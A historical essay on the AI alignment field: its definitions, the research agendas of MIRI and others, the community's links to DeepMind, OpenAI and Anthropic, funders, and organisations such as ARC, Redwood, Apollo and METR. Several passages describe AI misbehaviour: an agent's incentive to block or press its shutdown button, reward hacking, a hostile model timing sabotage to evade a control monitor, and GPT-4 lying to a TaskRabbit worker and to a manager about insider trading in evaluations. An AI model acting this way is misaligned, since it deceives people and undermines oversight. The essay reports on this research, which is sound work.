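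Christiano called his subject "AI control" until Bensinger suggested the word "alignment" to him by email. Christiano's 2018 essay, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. In his example, an AI buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. He called this AI aligned because it was trying to do what the user wanted, even though it was mistaken about what that was. Researchers now call alignment in this sense "intent alignment".

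The definitions also give different answers in more serious cases. Suppose an AI has hostile goals, but its builders have confined it so well that it can do only useful work. MIRI could count that as a success, but Russell and Christiano could not call the AI aligned. An AI that tries to help a farmer but misjudges a pesticide and poisons the valley is aligned by Christiano's definition and a failure by MIRI's. An AI that faithfully serves a dictator also meets Christiano's definition, but hardly Russell's, because Russell wrote about the values of the human race.

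Christiano thought MIRI's definition was far too broad. Almost everyone in AI believes their work leads to good outcomes, so the definition would include all of AI ethics and even research that only makes AI more capable. MIRI worried that researchers with a narrow definition would solve the problem as defined and lose sight of whether the future went well. Christiano's definition is more useful for research because it describes a problem that someone could solve. But solving that problem would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and the word "alignment" can wrongly suggest that it would.

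MIRI didn't use the word consistently either. Its 2014 definition was about an AI's goals, but by July 2016 it was using "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators". Bensinger later proposed admitting that the term covers at least three projects. The first is Christiano's. The second, and most ambitious, is to have an AI work out what would make the whole future good, as in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. The third is to get an AI to safely do a small number of specific, very difficult tasks. MIRI's example was making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without causing anything strange or harmful.

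Russell used one of the rejected names after all in the subtitle of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

### MIRI's agenda of 2014

Soares and Fallenstein divided the work into three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, making sure it lets its programmers correct their mistakes, and finding a way for it to learn what people value. Most of the agenda is about reliability, because that challenge had the most questions researchers could start on right away. These included the problems about decision theory and self-trust that LessWrong's readers already knew.

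Soares and Fallenstein thought that theory had to come before practice. As evidence, they cited an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. Nobody would have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that a superintelligence could surprise its builders in far worse ways, so the builders would need to test it and also understand why it should work.

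MIRI took computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of every possible move and reply. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what a practical chess program should approximate. MIRI wanted the same kind of description for an intelligent agent that acts in the real world. One weakness of the analogy is that chess has fixed rules and a definition of winning, which the real world lacks.

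The "shutdown problem" comes from the part of the agenda on correcting mistakes. The aim is an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, but that has no wish to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it:

1. The programmers give the agent one score for doing its job while nobody has pressed the button, and another for shutting down once somebody has.
2. Suppose that the agent expects 100 points from its job and 10 from shutting down. It then has a reason to keep people away from the button.
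3. The programmers raise the score for shutting down to 150. Now the agent has a reason to press the button, or to frighten somebody into pressing it.
4. Armstrong proposed a correction that always makes the two expected scores equal. At 100 points each, the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown.

This technique is called utility indifference, and Soares and Fallenstein considered it only a partial solution. An agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep the button working. It wouldn't repair a broken wire, and it might build a second machine without a button.

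The problem is good because anybody can understand it, propose an answer and learn exactly why the answer fails. But it assumes an agent with an explicit score that programmers can edit, and the neural networks that companies later built have no such score.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 six machine learning researchers published a rival list of problems, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Amodei and Steinhardt had questioned MIRI's strategy at the October 2013 meeting, and Christiano had taken part in MIRI's first workshop, so all three knew the older programme well.

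They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They didn't rely on superintelligence, and illustrated all five of their problems with a robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for seeing no mess by closing its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, although its owner is too busy to check every item.
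- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Side effects are hard to prevent. A programmer can subtract points when a robot breaks a vase, but nobody can list everything else it should leave alone. A robot penalized for any change to the room will also try to stop people from moving their own chairs. The programmer could instead penalize only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This allows for other people's actions, but somebody still has to define "nothing", and doing nothing is dangerous for a car on a motorway.

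Soares and Fallenstein had raised almost the same problem under the name "domesticity", asking how to tell an AI not to affect the physical world when its own memory chips are part of that world. Amodei and his colleagues instead suggested putting a simulated agent in a room full of vases, rewarding it only for moving a block, and testing whether it can learn to avoid the vases without being told to. A graduate student could start on this experiment right away and publish the result at an ordinary machine learning conference.

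Their approach attracted many more researchers because experiments can show that a method fails, which is often the quickest way to improve it, while MIRI had no powerful agents to test its theories on. The approach did not answer MIRI's main worry, since a robot that spares simulated vases may still behave differently when it is powerful enough that people cannot stop it. In July 2016 MIRI moved in the same direction by adding a second research agenda, on machine learning, and it renamed the original to tell the two apart, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*.

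### Berkeley and the Alignment Forum

In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Its central idea was that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2001 that an AI should be uncertain about its own goal, but Russell and his colleagues formulated this idea mathematically.

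Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Russell's students, worked out a simple case with Russell and two other Berkeley researchers in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth minus 10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2 points, and switching itself off has a value of zero. But if the robot waits, and the owner knows whether the action is good or bad, the owner will allow a good action and switch the robot off before a bad one. The expected value of waiting is 6 points, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

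This is a neater answer to the shutdown problem than utility indifference, because the robot has a reason to keep the switch working. But it works only while the owner knows better than the robot. Once the robot has learned all it can about its owner's wishes, it gains nothing by deferring to the owner. Yudkowsky listed this as one of the field's open problems, under the name "fully updated deference". Soares and Fallenstein had raised a related objection in 2014, that if programmers make a mistake in the rules by which an AI learns values, the AI will have a reason to protect those rules.

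Researchers in different places also needed somewhere to discuss such objections. In April 2018 Rohin Shah, a student at Russell's centre, started a newsletter that summarized new work on alignment. That July, the team behind LessWrong launched the Alignment Forum, which replaced a smaller forum that MIRI had run for its own kind of research. Only approved members can post there directly, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. The forum gave MIRI's theorists and the machine learning researchers a shared place to post, though critics could fairly object that it kept the field's main meeting place inside the community that had started the field. Its use of the word "alignment" also helped to establish that as the subject's name.

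In 2026 most alignment research consists of experiments on large language models and the agents that companies build from them. Researchers train these systems to behave as intended, test whether they cheat or deceive, study how they work inside, and look for ways to supervise them on tasks that people can't easily check.

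## The community's part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build many of the models that alignment researchers now study. All three had founders or early investors who met through this community or had read its arguments. This is awkward for the field because many of its members had hoped that nobody would build a powerful AI before someone knew how to make it safe. Some of the links are well documented, while others depend on what people said years later.

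### The Singularity Summits

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began supporting the Singularity Institute substantially in the winter of 2005–2006, when he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. His foundation gave $1,627,000 in total, and Jaan Tallinn gave $1,631,447, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. These were large sums for an institute whose 2009 budget was about half a million dollars.

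In 2006 Thiel, Ray Kurzweil and the institute founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that ran until 2012. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a typical programme had about 25 speakers over two days, and the audience regularly exceeded 800.

At the Summit, people who were trying to build AGI spoke alongside people who were afraid of it. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) describes the second Summit, in San Francisco. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, expected AI to arrive within ten years, and quite likely within five. He asked the audience to imagine machines working on ageing day and night, doing the work of 100,000 scientists. Steve Omohundro warned that a self-improving AI could be a dangerous competitor for resources. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, wasn't sure that progress was accelerating, since the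 world economy had grown at a fairly steady rate for a century.

Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that the Summit was valuable for spreading the institute's ideas. But it also brought AI builders together with Thiel, a rich investor, which made it a good place to raise money for building AI. Fear of AI wasn't Thiel's main reason for attending. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, he said at the 2009 Summit that his biggest worry was that the singularity would take too long. He has since said that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist" (New Statesman, 2025).

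### DeepMind

Shane Legg had worked for Ben Goertzel at Webmind around 2000. In 2008 he argued with Yudkowsky in the comments at Overcoming Bias. Legg understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving Friendliness first and building a powerful AGI only afterwards. He thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. He also thought the theory would take longer than the first powerful AGI, so a small group that insisted on finishing the theory first would lose to one that didn't. If somebody was going to set off a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety. He advised making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, because it was likely to be the one that mattered.

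Yudkowsky answered that safety determined what the design had to be and wasn't a part that engineers could add to it. Another reader saw no point in getting ahead of a rival without something better to offer. A third asked how much research it would take before going ahead at full speed gave a better expected result than continuing to study.

That question can be answered if the probabilities are known. Suppose a careful team's AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if they launch it now, and a 20 percent chance if they finish their research first. A careless rival's AI has an 80 percent chance. If *p* is the chance that the rival wins while the team waits, waiting carries a risk of 20 + 60*p* percent, so launching now is better only if *p* is more than one half. But the team has to guess all these numbers, and a team that wants to build will be tempted to overestimate *p*. The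 team's own progress may also make the rival hurry, which raises *p*.

Two years later Legg helped found a company to build AGI. He had met Demis Hassabis at University College London, where Hassabis studied neuroscience after a career designing computer games. Both men spoke at the Summit in August 2010, and Legg shared a panel there with Yudkowsky and Goertzel. Hodson calls Hassabis's lecture "an alibi". Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he needed a minute with Thiel.

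Accounts differ on how Hassabis got a meeting with Thiel. Business Insider, retelling a *New York Times* story, reports that Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house and talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight because he knew Thiel loved chess. Thiel agreed to a proper meeting the next day. Millicosm's *Book Review*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis, adds an earlier step: Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also gives Yudkowsky a part in the introduction. Hodson, who interviewed 25 people, doesn't mention Yudkowsky playing a part in it.

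These stories are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction before the chess conversation. The Summit's role is the best established, because its programme lists both founders. The accounts of Yudkowsky's role date from many years later, but several people give them and nobody seems to dispute them.

According to Hodson, Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Business Insider put his investment at about $2.25 million, which was roughly the same amount at the exchange rate of the time. Most other investors refused, and Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026) argues that their decision was reasonable because the company had no product or revenue.

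Tallinn's fund also invested in DeepMind. In a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that the fund missed the first round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

The community helped to supply DeepMind with a co-founder and most of its first money, but Hassabis's ambition didn't come from the community. In 1997 he told a Japanese games master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. A friend from his student days recalled that at twenty Hassabis had a plan for what he needed to do before he could go into AI. According to Hodson, the friend believed Hassabis had started his games company simply to get management experience.

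Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Hodson reports that before the sale, the two companies signed an agreement that put any future AGI under the control of an ethics board. One of his sources said all three DeepMind founders were on the board. The founders evidently took the danger of AGI seriously enough to bargain over it, but outsiders couldn't judge how well the board would work because neither company had published the members' names.

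### OpenAI

In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended the same book on his blog in February 2015 and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a second post he thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and others for reading drafts, so he was taking advice from both sides of the 2012 argument about the Singularity Institute.

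Musk's later lawsuit against Altman made some of their emails public. In one from May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. That December, they and several others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit.

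This is close to Legg's 2008 argument that a safety-minded group should try to build AGI before a careless one does. But Google's AI effort now included Legg's own company, DeepMind.

The creation of OpenAI horrified Yudkowsky. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), an anonymous repost of a news story, quotes him as saying that afterward he cried by himself late at night and thought, "We will not rise above."

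Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, used a similar comparison to defend Altman. In 2019, he had firmly opposed selling the company's AI because he worried about what the incentives would do to it. By November 2023, Achiam (2023) considered Altman's record on safety "far from perfect" but much better than the next most likely outcomes. He admitted he had a financial interest in OpenAI. His comparison also depends heavily on who the alternative would have been, which is hard to check.

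OpenAI started out as a challenger to Google, but another email from the lawsuit shows that seven years later its chief executive wanted to discourage new competitors. On 1 October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3, which people could run on their own computers, before a rival called Stability did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (email reproduced in Willison, 2026).

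### Anthropic

Dario Amodei was sceptical at first. In the 2011 conversation that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, he said the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to what happened. He also thought that a company such as Google or Facebook might change people's understanding of intelligent systems within a few years.

After *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei worked on safety in a more practical way. In 2017 he, Paul Christiano, Legg and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. About 900 answers were enough, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. At OpenAI Amodei also led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made the company's reputation.

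His co-author Chris Olah had a more direct link to the community. In 2012 he appeared at the Summit in a session for Thiel Fellows, young people whom Thiel pays to pursue their own projects instead of going to college.

Amodei, his sister Daniela, Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has since said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to take people he trusted and pursue his own. Four of the founders (both Amodeis, Olah and Jared Kaplan) later signed a Center for AI Safety statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025).

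Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Ten years earlier, on a call that included Amodei, he had told Karnofsky that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not". The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist whom a jury later found guilty of fraud, led the second round of $580 million in 2022. His trading firm, Alameda Research, donated $132,226 to MIRI. Anthropic's first backers were people who donated money to prevent an AI catastrophe, whereas Thiel had backed DeepMind because he wanted the future to arrive sooner.

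### Did the worry speed AI up?

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the idea, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai" (Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

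Altman was teasing Yudkowsky, who had blamed people like him for the coming end of the human race, so the superlative shouldn't count for much. He also couldn't know first-hand how DeepMind got its money. But he did know why he had started OpenAI, and his emails and posts from 2015 fit what he said, at least about the ideas. The emails and posts point more directly to Bostrom's book than to Yudkowsky, though much of the book's argument had come from Yudkowsky's writing.

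Evidence besides Altman's word suggests that the community accelerated AI development. DeepMind found an investor at the institute's own conference when nearly everyone else was refusing. Google's purchase of DeepMind then gave Altman a reason to start OpenAI, and disagreements at OpenAI led to Anthropic, so one early introduction may have had a large effect. Safety researchers also contributed to the technology. The method behind the backflip became reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use.

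The first argument against is that people outside the community were making the main advances. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had been working on them since the 1970s. The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don’t Know* recounts a conversation in which he told Bostrom that he expected people to misuse AI. Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, and Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". In 2012 he and two students built a neural network far better than its rivals at recognising objects in photographs. Google bought their small company the following year, before it bought DeepMind.

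Large companies were also interested in general AI. In 2011 Tallinn told Karnofsky that Google was "actually" working on AGI, and named the engineer who led the work. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, by late 2012 Thiel refused to put more money into DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found "too mainstream" a bizarre description for 2012. But if Thiel was even roughly right, DeepMind needed an eccentric backer for only about two years.

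A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten made the related argument that nobody else would slow down if OpenAI did, so at least one group that cared about alignment should be in the race. This justifies joining an existing race better than it justifies helping to start one, and in 2010 hardly any companies were openly trying to build AGI.

The records show who met whom and who invested, but not what would have happened if Thiel had stayed at home that August. Hassabis might have found another investor in six months or gone back to neuroscience. The community probably made companies devoted to AGI appear earlier, perhaps by a few years. A much larger effect seems unlikely, because the growth in computing power, the advances in neural networks and the interest of Google and its competitors didn't depend on Yudkowsky or his readers. A few years could still matter a great deal if safety research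 needed the time.

DeepMind got its first funding mostly because of enthusiasm for AGI. The Singularity Summit had brought together people who were enthusiastic about AGI and people who warned about it. Worry about AI was a stated motive for founding OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are better evidence than DeepMind that fear of AI can lead people to build it.

### The statement of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first company devoted solely to AI to sell shares to the public. It raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a new statement against the company. Anthropic's founders had signed the nonprofit's earlier statement on extinction.

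*The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long. It points out that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". A preface says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

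The signers included Nate Soares, MIRI's president; Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked out the off-switch game; and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Five signers had spoken at the Singularity Summits: Tegmark, Douglas Hofstadter, Bill McKibben, Gary Marcus and Steven Pinker. More than a thousand people had signed within a week.

The coalition's breadth is impressive but makes the statement harder to interpret. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI as fast as possible, signed alongside the leaders of PauseAI, who want to stop it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) sets out the organisers' own charges, including that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Verdon presumably wasn't objecting to weaker safety bills. The phrase "self-serving regulation" is vague enough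 for people to sign whether they think Anthropic wants too little regulation or too much.

A more specific charge is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. The usual argument for dropping such a commitment is that a company that pauses alone will fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which then gives everyone a reason to loosen them further. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a retreat across the industry.

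Anthropic has given two main reasons for building frontier models, the most capable models of their time. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, it argued that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study it. It has also argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

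The first reason is strong because much current alignment research needs advanced models, though a company could study such models without trying to sell the best one. The second reason repeats Legg's argument, and the calculation about waiting applies to it too. The argument works if rivals would go just as fast without Anthropic and if Anthropic's models are safer than theirs. The first condition is doubtful because each strong new model puts pressure on rival companies, and nobody has measured how much.

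Some evidence supports the second condition. In 2026 Tegmark's institute graded nine AI companies on safety and ranked Anthropic first, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's grade was a C+, so Tegmark could, without contradicting himself, rank it above its competitors and sign a statement that it wasn't safe.

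## The spread of alignment organisations, 2014 to 2023

At the start of 2014, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and very few other places offered paid jobs in alignment. Ten years later there were dozens. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 69 technical research groups, of which only 16 began before 2021 and 33 began between 2021 and 2023 (McAleese, 2025). The only closures it lists are three from 2024, so it probably omits some groups that failed earlier.

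The table below covers eleven of the best-known organisations. The last column shows whether the founders came to alignment through LessWrong or effective altruism. "Partly" means only some founders did, or their ties were loose.

| Organisation | Began | Founders and what they did before | Early funder | Kind of work | Through LessWrong or effective altruism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Max Tegmark (physicist at MIT), Jaan Tallinn (Skype), Viktoriya Krakovna (Harvard student) and two others | Tallinn, then Elon Musk | Grants and advocacy | Partly: Tallinn and Krakovna did, Tegmark came from physics |
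| AI Impacts | 2014 | Katja Grace (MIRI), Paul Christiano (Berkeley student) | MIRI, then the Future of Life Institute | Forecasting | Yes |
| Ought | 2017 | Andreas Stuhlmüller (Stanford researcher) | Open Philanthropy | Using AI to help people reason | Yes |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2019 | Jason Matheny (head of a US intelligence research agency) | Open Philanthropy | Policy research for governments | Partly: he had once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute |
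| Redwood Research | 2021 | Buck Shlegeris (MIRI), Nate Thomas, Bill Zito | Open Philanthropy | Experiments, later AI control | Yes |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | 2021 | Paul Christiano (OpenAI) | Open Philanthropy | Theory | Yes |
| Conjecture | 2022 | Connor Leahy and Sid Black (EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models), Gabriel Alfour | Private investors | Research by a company | Partly: they came from open-source AI but announced the company on LessWrong |
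| FAR.AI | 2022 | Adam Gleave (Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley), Karl Berzins | Open Philanthropy | Finding weaknesses in AI systems | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Dan Hendrycks (Berkeley student), Oliver Zhang (Stanford student) | FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy | Research and public statements | Partly: Hendrycks took career advice from an effective altruist group but doesn't call himself one |
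| Apollo Research | 2023 | Marius Hobbhahn (doctoral student at Tübingen) and colleagues | Open Philanthropy | Testing models for deception | Yes |
| METR | 2023, after starting inside ARC | Beth Barnes (OpenAI) | The Audacious Project (first large grant) | Testing what AI agents can do | Yes |

None of the eleven organisations is wholly independent of the community, but this result depends on which organisations are listed. McAleese's tables also include the AI Now Institute (2017) and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2018), which grew out of worries about discrimination, surveillance and the use of personal data. The largest technical team in the tables, with about 50 people, is at the AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023.

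### A few large funders

Open Philanthropy was an early funder of seven of the eleven organisations. CSET received $55 million for its first five years. By 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety, or 12 percent of its giving. That total may omit some grants, because Open Philanthropy says it committed $168 million in 2024 alone.

A founder who persuaded one grantmaker could open an institute without a university post, a product or a long track record. This suited people whose plans would have looked odd to an academic committee, and it explains why so many of the groups are independent nonprofits. The Future of Humanity Institute's troubles at Oxford had shown the drawbacks of working inside a university.

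Jaan Tallinn was the other steady source of money. Since 2019 much of his funding has gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Under the fund's unusual procedure, several advisers each state how valuable the first dollars to an applicant would be and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more. A program then allocates each adviser's share of the budget in small steps, always to the applicant for whom that adviser thinks the next dollar would do the most good. One enthusiastic adviser can therefore get a strange project funded even if the others think it is worthless.

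The FTX Future Fund was much bigger and lasted nine months. Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched it in February 2022, with Nick Beckstead in charge and the philosopher William MacAskill on the team. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* counts 262 grants worth $132 million in the first four months, about $32 million of it for AI safety. The EA Forum page puts the fund's lifetime total at around $100 million. The larger figure may include money the fund promised but never paid.

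On 10 November 2022, as Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange was collapsing, the whole FTX Future Fund team resigned. They wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. The exchange filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some university researchers never got the money they were promised, and others tried to return theirs before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). ARC said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to the exchange's customers. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the same area while it worked out how much more it would have to fund.

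The collapse of FTX hurt people who had left jobs or hired staff because they were promised funding, but the field kept growing. McAleese lists 10 new technical groups from 2023, compared with 14 from 2022. The main effect was probably to make the field even more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

### Training programmes

The training programmes that started in the 2020s do a similar job to the Singularity Institute's 2009 visiting fellowships, but on a larger scale. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative in late 2021. It pays newcomers a stipend to spend a few months on a project supervised by established researchers. In the summer of 2022 it had about 6 mentors and 31 scholars, according to a reader's comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022).

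MATS reports that 80 percent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10 percent founded an organisation. Hobbhahn, who started Apollo, was a MATS scholar. But MATS accepts only a small share of its applicants, so many of its scholars might have entered the field anyway. For training programmes in general, Longterm Wiki puts the share of participants who change careers at 37 percent, at a cost of $5,000 to $40,000 per career change.

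By 2026 the field was training new people faster than it could employ them. Research fellowships expected to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates that year, about twice as many people as McAleese had found in the whole field in 2025. Employers mainly wanted senior researchers who could work without supervision and managers who could run a growing office, and three-month fellowships produced few of either.

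### Leaving the companies

Paul Christiano left OpenAI to start ARC at about the time that Dario Amodei and his colleagues left to found Anthropic. Beth Barnes also left OpenAI and joined Christiano at ARC in 2022. Only ARC and METR, of the eleven organisations, had founders who came straight from a leading AI company, so funding explains more of the eleven than departures do. But former employees know how the companies train and test their models, and the companies are more likely to give them access.

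People have continued to leave AI companies for new organisations, and funders now encourage it. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, tells staff at the leading companies that many of them could do more good by starting their own projects, and offers to fund them. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and then at the British government's AI institute.

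### Arguments about method

Alignment researchers disagreed about how to work on the problem, and often found it easier to start a new group than to share one.

ARC bet on theory. Its best-known problem, which Christiano and two colleagues published in December 2021, is called eliciting latent knowledge. It goes like this:

1. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the owners watch through a camera.
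2. A thief takes the diamond and sticks a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal calculations include the fact that the diamond has gone, but the picture on the screen looks fine.
3. The owners train a second program, a "reporter", to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where they know the answer.
4. One possible reporter says what the AI knows. Another works out what a person looking at the screen would believe, and says that. In every case that the owners can check, the two give the same answer.

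This is the same difficulty as Yudkowsky's fifteen examples of smiles, which fitted two rules equally well. ARC asked the public for solutions in early 2022 and awarded 32 prizes, but nobody solved the problem. ARC's standard was strict, and it rejected any proposal if someone could imagine a plausible case where it would fail.

Redwood tried experiments instead, and later stopped assuming that developers would know whether a model was aligned. Its programme, called AI control, studies how to use a powerful model safely even though it may be hostile. In a typical set-up, a weaker model that people trust reads everything the stronger one writes and passes the most suspicious parts to a human. Even weak checks can be useful. If a hostile model tries to sabotage its work 20 times, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of being spotted, it has only about a 12 percent chance of never being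 caught. Once it is caught, its owners can switch it off or retrain it. This reasoning holds only if the attempts are independent and none of the early ones is disastrous, and a clever model might wait to act until a single attempt could do serious damage.

FAR.AI looked for hidden weaknesses in AI systems. Gleave and his colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. Amateurs could defeat their program, but it won almost every game against KataGo by luring it into a situation that it misjudged. An amateur then learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. So a system can be superhuman on average and still fail badly against an opponent who looks for its mistakes. This is a problem for plans to have one AI supervise another, because the supervised AI may look for its supervisor's mistakes.

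Apollo Research tested whether models deceive people. In late 2023 its researchers had GPT-4 play a stock trader at an imaginary firm. They put the model under pressure to make money, gave it an illegal inside tip, and told it that management disapproved of insider trading. It often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a false reason for the trade. The test showed that a model could mislead its user without anyone training it to, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers had designed the scenario to encourage this behaviour.

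The organisations also disagreed about how to deal with the AI companies. Leahy of Conjecture came to think that technical work alone would be too slow, and Andrea Miotti, who had worked there on policy, started the campaign group ControlAI in 2023 to press governments for limits on AI. ARC and Apollo wanted access to the newest models, which only the companies could give them.

### How METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center

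Barnes set up a small team at ARC in 2022, called ARC Evals, to find out whether a language model could do dangerous things by itself. The team listed what an AI would need to do to keep running on the internet without its owners, such as earning money, renting a server and copying itself there. It then gave a model some tools and watched how many of these tasks the model could do.

OpenAI let the team try an early version of GPT-4 before release and described the results in March 2023. The model couldn't complete the whole plan. In an episode that became famous, it messaged a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get help with a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had trouble seeing. A researcher was carrying out some of the steps for it, so the episode is better evidence that the model could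 invent a useful lie than that it could act alone.

This work had little in common with ARC's theoretical research. It needed engineers, a steady supply of test tasks and good relations with several companies, while the theorists needed time to think. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC. On 4 December it became an independent nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). In 2025, McAleese counted 31 people at METR and 4 at ARC.

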